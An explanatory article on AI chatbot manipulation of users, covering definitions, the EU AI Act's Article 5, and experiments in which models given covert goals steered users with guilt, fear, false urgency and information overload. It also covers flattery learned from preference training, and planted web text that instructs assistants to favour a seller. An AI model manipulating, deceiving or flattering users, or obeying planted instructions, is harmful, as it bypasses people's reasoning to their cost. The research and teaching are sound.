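# How AI systems can manipulate their users, and what to teach about it

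## What counts as manipulation, and who may be behind it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude work similarly. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained to produce likely continuations of text and then trained further to answer helpfully. People now ask chatbots questions they once took to a search engine, a shop assistant, a doctor or a friend, so whoever can shape the answers can influence what those people believe, buy and do. AI manipulation is influence of this kind that works by bypassing a person's ability to reason.

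Manipulation by chatbots could reach many people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily. The most common purpose was searching for information (42%), and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. One adult in five asked for medical advice, 13% got news, 10% looked for emotional support or advice, and 4% wanted companionship. Among chatbot users alone, roughly a fifth looked for emotional support or advice and a twelfth wanted companionship. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, against 23% of those aged 65 and over.

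In the February survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one adult in ten reads these summaries but uses no chatbot. Politics is still a minor use of chatbots. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, put the share at 8%. Health is a larger use, and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that nearly all who use chatbots for it consider the information helpful. That finding measures only satisfaction, since people who were steered by an answer without noticing would also call it helpful. Outside the United States, the figures are rougher and come from the companies. OpenAI claimed in 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

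### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Suppose a user who sleeps badly asks a chatbot which sleep supplement to buy. Almost any useful reply will influence her, so influence alone cannot be the problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" as its broadest term, meaning any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does.

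Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and open aims. The chatbot tells the user what trials found about each supplement, how weak some of that evidence is, what the supplements cost, and whether the company behind the chatbot earns a commission. She can check all of this, and she may end up buying nothing.

Manipulation bypasses the user's reasoning. Suppose the chatbot service has stored a note from an earlier conversation that she is afraid of losing her job. At two in the morning, the chatbot tells her that colleagues notice when someone has not slept, and that the premium brand could arrive tomorrow. Both statements may be true, but together they use her fear to sell the product, and they leave out the commission on the sale. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, as when the chatbot cites a clinical trial that never took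 place.

Coercion and nudging are not manipulation, though people often confuse them with it. Coercion takes options away. If the company locks two years of the user's sleep records until she subscribes to a monthly delivery of pills, she understands what is happening but has no acceptable alternative. A nudge changes how the options are laid out and leaves all of them open, as when the list starts with the cheapest supplement. A nudge can easily become manipulation, however. If a manufacturer has paid for first place and the user assumes the list is ranked on merit, the layout works because its purpose is hidden from her.

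Researchers disagree over whether manipulation has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see, which is the most common view in the field. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but a poor definition of it. The law also takes the wider view, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* include techniques that people notice but still cannot resist. If a countdown clock appeared beside the supplement, for example, many shoppers would know it was a sales trick and hurry anyway. A lesson that taught people to look only for hidden influence would miss this kind of manipulation.

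### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from bypassing someone's reasoning, and by their definition every case of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the changed belief or action leaves the person worse off.

The frightened user may close the window and buy nothing, or buy the pills and sleep better. In both cases the chatbot exploited her fear, but she ended up no worse off. A user can also be harmed without being manipulated, for example if she takes a supplement on a chatbot's careful, honest advice and it reacts badly with a medicine she forgot to mention. An investigator who looks only at outcomes will miss the first kind of case and wrongly include the second. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative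 techniques (propensity) separately from how much people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). They found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) think that hidden influence can sometimes be harmless or even good, and they ask whether an influence is manipulation before they ask whether it is wrong. In their study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each discussed an everyday question with OpenAI's GPT-4o over five to ten exchanges. The researchers gave the model a harmful hidden incentive for some participants, such as steering them toward spending and sponsored products, and a prosocial one for others, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. For a third group, the model had no hidden incentive. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.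 Their ratings moved about 10 points in the intended direction under harmful incentives, but the movement under prosocial ones was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers attribute this to the prosocial model pushing people toward views they already held, which left little room for change. One may also doubt whether a chatbot manipulates anyone by mentioning a cheaper product, whatever its instructions. Akbulut and colleagues would answer that bypassing a person's reasoning always counts against an act, even when a good result outweighs it. Both positions allow that manipulation can do more good than harm, but they disagree about whether there is still something to regret when it does.

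### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Developers train a chatbot to produce answers instead of writing them in advance. They first give the model an enormous amount of text, including textbooks, web pages, forum arguments and advertising, and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. At this stage, the model can continue a medical leaflet or a sales pitch equally well, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions.

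The model learns that tendency from example answers. People write good replies to sample requests, and the model is trained to imitate them. In the next stage, preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a second model that predicts which answers people will rate highly. This second model scores the chatbot's answers, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. This rewards answers people approve of, whether because they are accurate or because they say what people like to hear. Developers also train the chatbot on problems with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, but advice on sleep, for example, can rarely be checked against a known answer.

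Training usually fixes the model before a conversation starts, and everything else reaches it as text. The company running the service begins that text with a system prompt, a set of instructions the user normally does not see. If the service has a memory, it inserts notes from earlier conversations. When the chatbot searches the web or opens a file, the contents are added to the same text. Markers separate instructions from material, but the model has only been trained to respect them, so a sentence on a web page can act as a command.

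The user with the sleep problem sees only her question and the model's answer. The model may also have worked from an instruction to favour a partner's products, a note about her job, three shop pages and a press release.

### Four sources of influence

Each of these stages gives someone, or in one case no one, a way to bend the answer.

| Source of influence | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
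| Training effects that nobody intended | Training text, preference training | The chatbot praises the user's plan to double the dose, because raters liked agreeable answers |
| Choices of the company that runs the service | System prompt, memory, page design, advertising | The system prompt tells the chatbot to mention a sponsor's brand first |
| Outsiders who plant content | Web pages, files and messages that the chatbot reads | A seller hides a line on its shop page telling AI assistants to rank its pills top |
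| People who use AI against someone else | The whole system is their tool | A fraudster runs a fake "sleep clinic" chatbot that collects card details |

Users cannot tell from the wording of an answer which of these four sources is behind it. "The premium brand works best" could come from any of them, but each needs a different remedy. Only the developer can retrain a model. The company can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, if it is willing. Planted text calls for filters and for users who check the original page. Banks and the police need to deal with the fake clinic.

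The commercial motive for manipulation has recently become concrete. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reported that a pilot of advertising in ChatGPT had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. An advertisement that users recognise as one is ordinary persuasion, but a company that earns money from what its users buy also has a reason to care how the chatbot answers, and users cannot inspect the system prompt.

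### Whether a model without intentions can manipulate

The definitions above are hard to apply to the unintended effects of training. If no person meant the chatbot to flatter or frighten the user, it is unclear whether anyone manipulated them.

One view is that an AI system cannot itself manipulate anyone. Definitions of manipulation, including the one used by Akbulut and colleagues, tend to contain a word like "deliberately". A manipulator has an aim and exploits a weakness to achieve it, whereas a language model has no stake in whether anybody buys pills; it produces text that is probable and that raters would have liked. On this view, a flattering chatbot is like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos light. The scale misleads people, and even pleases them, but only its makers could be called manipulative, and only if they built it that way on purpose. The DeepMind experiments cannot settle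 the matter, because the researchers gave the model its covert goal in the system prompt.

The other answer is yes, in a functional sense. The definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* attributes intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require a human-like mind, but it does require a systematic pattern that serves an objective, which excludes accidents such as a single unlucky sentence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests how such a pattern might arise. A system trained on human feedback is rewarded based on people's reactions. If it can easily influence people, changing them becomes one way to get more reward, and training may reinforce behaviour that does this. Researchers can look for this possibility by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows which quantities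 affect which, and checking whether a path to the reward runs through the user's beliefs or habits.

A weakness of the functional answer is that it relies on planning, which observers attribute to the system. A habit of flattery learned in training may involve no planning at the moment of use. The incentive account is stronger because it requires only a regular pattern and a reward that explains it. That is enough for someone learning to recognise manipulation, since the pressure on the user is the same whether or not anybody intended it. Intention still matters when deciding whom to blame.

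### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

European lawmakers mostly chose the second of these answers. In the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the ban on manipulation covered only systems intended to modify behaviour. The final text also covers systems that change behaviour without being intended to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. *Prohibited practices*, by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the prohibitions in Article 5 have been in place since 2 February 2025.

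Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if three conditions are all met. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same threshold of significant harm. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that two more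 prohibitions, on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, joined the article on 2 December 2026.

In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques can "game" training on human feedback, and that the prohibition can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. Merely incidental manipulation does not count if the company has taken appropriate precautions. A chatbot that simply gets facts wrong will often fall outside the prohibition too, if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards, and not aimed it at sensitive fields such as health. Lawful persuasion stays legal, and advertising is not inherently manipulative. Loneliness is not among the vulnerabilities that Article 5(1)(b) protects, which matters for companion chatbots (those designed or used as a friend,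 partner or confidant), but exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

Most excluded cases are excluded because the harm is not significant enough. To judge significance, the Commission lists severity, context and cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how long the harm lasts and whether it can be undone. Its examples of significant harm include a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. A chatbot that scares a user into buying one €30 jar of useless pills would probably fall below the threshold, but one that persuades her to replace a prescribed heart medicine with them would probably meet it. Scale counts, but the effect on each individual must still be material and significant, so a small loss repeated across a million users does not obviously qualify. Akbulut and colleagues worry about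 that case, and they set a lower threshold partly because minor harm to individuals can add up to large harm to a society.

All of this is the European Commission's reading, which does not bind the courts. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the page announcing the guidelines, leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A practice that Article 5 does not prohibit may still break other laws. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling, does not require significant harm. Under it, even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. The €30 jar is more likely to fall under consumer law than under the AI Act.

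## Judging a claim that an AI system persuades people

Claims about AI persuasion usually come with a single number, such as an 81% rise in the odds of agreement or a ten-point change in belief. What that number means depends on the experiment that produced it, and most of these experiments share the same design.

### The standard experiment

Researchers first ask each participant how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant either to talk to the chatbot or to join a control group that does something else, such as reading about the same subject. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare how much the ratings changed in each group.

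Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk to a chatbot about sleep supplements are probably already more interested in supplements. If a computer randomly assigns people to groups, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any later difference then comes from the conversation or from chance. Researchers show how much chance could matter by reporting a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

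Suppose a company tests a chatbot that recommends a sleep supplement. The test has three groups of 200 people, and each person rates the statement "This supplement is worth buying". The numbers are invented.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks to the chatbot | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Reads a leaflet with the same arguments | 40 | 49 | +9 |
| Solves an unrelated puzzle | 40 | 44 | +4 |

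The company could advertise a 12-point effect. But people who only solved a puzzle also moved by 4 points, perhaps because the first question made them think about their sleep or they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The chatbot moved people 8 points more than the puzzle did and 3 points more than the leaflet did. Someone who wants to know whether the chatbot sells pills needs the 8-point difference, and someone deciding whether chatbots need stricter rules than leaflets needs the 3-point difference.

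A before-and-after comparison can also miss an effect. If the puzzle group had dropped by 5 points while the chatbot group stayed at 40, the chatbot would appear to have done nothing, although it had kept the belief from weakening.

### What an 81% rise in the odds means

One of the most quoted figures in this field comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). They paid 900 people in the United States to hold short written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side, against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Half of the debates were personalised, meaning the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The comparison group debated a human who received none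 of this information. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after about ten minutes of opening statements, rebuttals and conclusions.

When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in that comparison group. Odds are the number of people with an outcome divided by the number without it. If a human would persuade 30 people in 100, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, which corresponds to about 44 people in 100, an increase of 14 people, or a little under half. If the human would persuade only 10 in 100, the same rise in odds would bring the number to about 17. Converting the 81.2% into a number of people therefore requires knowing what share of the comparison group was persuaded.

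Salvi and colleagues also report that when personalised GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This follows from the odds of 1.812 to 1, which mean that GPT-4 wins 1.812 out of every 2.812 decided pairs. The 64.4% excludes ties, which can be common on a five-point scale. If 40% of pairs were tied, for example, GPT-4 would win about 39% of all pairs and the human about 21%.

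The estimate is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the rise in odds runs from 26.0% to 160.7%, which corresponds to winning between 56% and 72% of decided pairs. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to argue. Personalised GPT-4's advantage over humans therefore came partly from the absence of this backlash.

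In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error and withdrew the study's finding of a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the participants' details. Many readers had taken the study as proof that personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive. After the correction, personalised GPT-4 still had odds 48.7% higher than the ordinary version, but the interval ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so chance could explain the gap. Personalised GPT-4's advantage over human debaters stands. Teaching material based on the 2025 version may need changing.

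Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI in about three debates out of four, so it did not win by passing as a person. However, its human opponents were ordinary paid participants with a few minutes to write, and many were defending views they did not hold. An analysis restricted to opponents who believed their own side gave a similar result with a much wider interval. The effect was not statistically significant on topics where opinions were strong. The researchers call their work a proof of concept, and it does not show how GPT-4 would fare against a campaign professional or in a conversation that arose naturally.

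### The Google DeepMind experiments

People often ask chatbots for advice but rarely hold timed debates with them. Akbulut and colleagues studied something closer to asking for advice in nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain (3,590), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). Some discussed a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, and some compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation.

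About a third of the participants, the control group, turned over information cards instead of chatting. The cards also argued for one side, so the comparison resembles the one between a chatbot and a leaflet. The other participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, whose system prompt gave it a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund. One version of the prompt also specified manipulative cues for the model to use. The other specified no cues and instructed the model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

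The researchers then counted strengthened and flipped beliefs. A belief was strengthened if a participant who already leaned the model's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. It was flipped if a participant who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

The researchers also measured behaviour. Participants could sign a petition or ask to consult a financial or health adviser, which cost them nothing. They could also give up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen strategy or try the supplement. The bonus for the policy task was $3 in the United States. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants this only at the end.

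Each odds ratio in the table is the odds of an outcome after a conversation divided by the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Subject | Outcome | Model told to use manipulative cues | Model given only a covert goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Public policy | Flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
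| Public policy | Signing the petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Public policy | Donating bonus money | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance | Flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Asking for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance | Investing bonus money | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
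| Health | Strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | Flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Asking for an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health | Spending bonus money on a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The largest odds ratio, 4.76, comes from finance, where 49% of eligible participants strengthened their belief after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, against 17% after reading the cards. In health, the model's share was higher, at 59%, but 58% did so after reading the cards alone. The odds ratio in health is close to 1 because the cards worked almost as well as the model, so the table doesn't show that people are four times easier to manipulate about money than about medicine.

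Participants' behaviour changed less than their beliefs. In finance, 62% of participants invested bonus money after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, against 52% in the control group. Donations in the policy task rose only from 12% to 15%, and the interval for that effect includes 1, so there may have been no effect. Besides investing, signing a petition was the only action on which the conversations had a clear effect.

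In one health result, the model was less persuasive than the cards. When it had only a covert goal, 50% of eligible participants strengthened their preference for the supplement it promoted, compared with 58% after reading the cards. The cards in this task looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which may have made them unusually convincing. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that safety training made the model stick too closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 in the policy task. The result was barely significant after correction for multiple tests. It does not show that health advice is safe from manipulation, since the model with manipulative instructions did flip more preferences than the cards.

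Results also differed between countries. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the health and policy tasks, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pooled the chatbot and card groups, so they don't show in which country the chatbot made the most difference compared with the cards. But people in the three countries did respond differently to the experiment as a whole, which is a good reason to test in each country.

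### Why more manipulative cues did not mean more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues searched the model's replies, in the policy conversations only, for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. A goal alone can therefore be enough to produce manipulative language. But the 8.8% doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use, where it may have no such goal.

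The model asked to use cues did so more than three times as often as the model that was not asked. In the policy task, though, 56% of eligible participants strengthened their belief after talking to the first model, and 55% did after talking to the second. If cues drove persuasion, the difference should have been much larger. Both models could also persuade with ordinary arguments, and the measure of efficacy includes that persuasion too. In large experiments on political persuasion cited by Akbulut and colleagues, the amount of factual information in the replies mattered more than personalisation.

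Some cues may also make a model less persuasive. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, while those that disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings tended to be more successful. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The causation could also run the other way, with a model appealing to guilt because the user is resisting persuasion.

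The counts are uncertain because a language model produced them. Its labels matched those of experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but its accuracy against human raters fell to 57.3% on a set of mostly difficult cases. Experts agreed with the model only slightly better than chance, and with lay raters no better than chance. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to suggest a real difference, but neither percentage is reliable to the decimal point.

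### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

The PUPPET study by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, used questions that people might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. The study paired each hidden incentive with a belief to measure. For the investment question, participants rated the statement that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.

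Participants moved by about 10 points under harmful incentives, compared with an average of 1.4 points when the chatbot had no hidden incentive, a difference of roughly 8 or 9 points. Across harmful and prosocial incentives combined, the average move was 5.8 points, which the researchers describe as a small effect. Individual changes varied widely in both the incentive and control groups, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 22 points, so many people moved for reasons unrelated to a hidden incentive.

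Giving the chatbot a detailed profile of the participant made no detectable difference. Under harmful incentives, beliefs moved 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 without it. This fits the corrected result of the debate study. However, a questionnaire filled in before one conversation is a poor substitute for what a chatbot might learn about someone over months. Some of the belief statements are not clearly harmful. A lonely person who comes to agree that AI can provide emotional support may be more open to dependence on a chatbot, or may have had a helpful conversation.

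The researchers used the same data to test software meant to detect manipulation. They took prompts from four earlier detection projects, had GPT-4o use them to score all 1,035 conversations, and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved in either direction. The correlation would be 1 for a perfect detector of movement and 0 for a useless one. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The best, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in how far beliefs moved.

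Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still do their intended job of classifying language. A conversation can contain obvious pressure that the user ignores, or a mild suggestion that changes her mind. Much of the movement was probably also noise, which no detector could predict. When the researchers had four language models predict each participant's final rating directly, the correlations between predicted and actual change rose to between 0.38 and 0.46. The improvement is real, but the models also had the starting rating, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. A teacher who recommends a manipulation detector should not promise that a low score means the user was unaffected.

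### Tests in which a computer plays the user

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what researchers may do to participants. Many tests therefore use a second language model in place of the user. One of the larger tests, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 scenarios written with the help of a language model, covering emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic questions and decisions where the rules are unclear. GPT-4o played a user with a given personality and weaknesses, and each of 13 models played the assistant for four rounds. GPT-4o then scored the 13,000 conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

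Such a test can compare models under nearly the same conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, clearly above the other nine models. The test can also show how instructions change behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.41 points lower on encouraging dependence and 1.03 lower on emotional blackmail when instructed to respect the user's autonomy, and it scored higher on both when instructed to steer the user or prolong the conversation. Neither set of instructions much changed how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. Developers can run comparisons like these before release, including with prompts too dangerous to try on real people.

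The test cannot show that anyone would be manipulated, because the "user" was GPT-4o and an AI judge rated the conversations. Yue and colleagues report a strong correlation (−0.89) between manipulation scores and the simulated user's resistance, but they calculated it from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual conversations. The judge also saw the assistant's private reasoning, so it could score a model as manipulative for a plan that never reached the user. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users may lack the unpredictable emotions and resistance of real people.

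The DeepMind experiments allow a direct comparison, because Akbulut and colleagues ran policy conversations with both simulated users and real participants. When the model was told to use manipulative cues, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained at least one, against 30.3% with real participants. When it was given only a covert goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The two conditions ranked in the same order with simulated users, but the rates were more than twice as high. When the model was told simply to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%. A simulated test is thus better suited to ranking models or prompts than to estimating how often users will meet manipulation, and it gives very little information about how many will change their minds.

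### What developers test

Google has used the DeepMind method on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published the first results in the model card, the document that accompanies a model's release, and in a November 2025 report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, including manipulation, from its most advanced models. Akbulut and colleagues later added the cue counts and the detailed results by subject and country. They also published their testing materials, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on other models.

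Akbulut and colleagues list documents from other companies that refer to manipulation or related ideas, such as Meta's model card for Llama 3, a 2024 Anthropic study of how persuasive language models are, and OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025. These documents are not equivalent. A study of persuasiveness addresses a broader question than whether a model manipulates. A specification describes how a model should behave, so a test is needed to show whether it does.

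Developers also have to choose what to measure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but before release, developers can most reliably observe the model's behaviour. Because cues predicted success so poorly, a company that reports only a low rate of manipulative language has not shown that its model leaves people's beliefs alone. Reporting only small belief changes is also not enough, since the model may still manipulate often but with little success.

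### A checklist for headline figures

These questions apply to a company's safety report as much as to a newspaper story.

- What did the control group do? Doing nothing, reading one-sided cards and debating a person are different comparisons, and each gives a different effect. Without a control group, the figure is only a before-and-after change.
- What scale is the figure on? For an odds ratio, look for the percentage of people in each group. For an average change in points, look for the length of the scale and how widely individuals varied.
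- Did participants have anything real to lose? Moving a slider costs nothing. Giving up part of a $3 bonus is better evidence, but it is still a long way from a pension or a course of treatment.
- Did the change last? In the debate study, the DeepMind experiments and PUPPET, participants gave their final ratings in the same session. None of these results shows what they believed a month later.
- Who took part? All three studies recruited people through online platforms that pay for such tasks. In PUPPET, 72% of participants already used AI frequently or daily. Results from such a group may not hold for a child, a frightened patient or someone who has never used a chatbot.
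- Would people have this conversation by choice? The debaters had to argue an assigned side, and DeepMind's participants had to exchange at least five rounds of messages. PUPPET's participants chose from a list of everyday questions, but they too were paid to keep talking. At home, a user can close the window after one irritating reply, or carry on for hours with a chatbot she likes.

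## Recognising persuasion by argument in conversation

A chatbot can change someone's mind by argument alone, without flattery, fear or any other psychological trick. Suppose a user doubts that her city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and says so to a chatbot instructed to support the charge. She writes that shops will lose customers. Almost at once the chatbot replies with turnover figures from other cities, a survey of shopkeepers and the share of customers who arrive by bus. She objects that poorer drivers will suffer, and it makes four more claims about who owns cars, who breathes the exhaust and how the city could spend the money. After ten minutes she has read about thirty claims for the charge and none against it. She has no counter-evidence ready, and checking all the claims would take an afternoon.

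If the claims are accurate and the chatbot is open about its aim, this is rational persuasion. It becomes manipulation when the chatbot conceals its aim, or makes claims so fast that she gives in to their number without weighing them. She can't easily tell the difference from inside the conversation, because the same sentences could appear in either case.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

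The largest set of experiments on this kind of persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. The experiments followed the standard design, with a scale from 0 to 100 and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes.

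Conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people's opinions by 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

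Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much each feature of a chatbot adds to its effect. All figures are points on the 0–100 scale.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | Best of several drafts against an ordinary reply | 7.3 | 2.3 |
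| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | Best of several drafts against an ordinary reply | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompting | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Model size | Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Personalisation | Information about the participant against none | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to continue text, including preference training. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the 3.5-point difference between them to post-training. OpenAI does not disclose its methods, so outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible. The researchers estimate that even a model trained with a hundred times more computing power than today's largest would gain only 3.2 points.

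Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They built a model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion, rather than how much people will like it. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant received the one with the highest prediction. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group without a large company's budget could run a highly persuasive chatbot. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations brought no measurable gain.

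### Why the number of claims matters

The model was most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, and less so when told to use well-known psychological techniques. Two of these techniques, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking open questions and listening before making a case), were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

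Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so some other feature of fact-heavy replies may have contributed to the persuasion.

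More claims could persuade a user in several ways. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list is also more likely to include an argument that this user finds convincing. Or she may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without examining the claims. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, although only the last involves a failure of reasoning.

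### Accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises

A language model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

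Making claims false does not seem to make them more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when it had ordinary instructions to use facts. It seems more likely that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of well-supported ones. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

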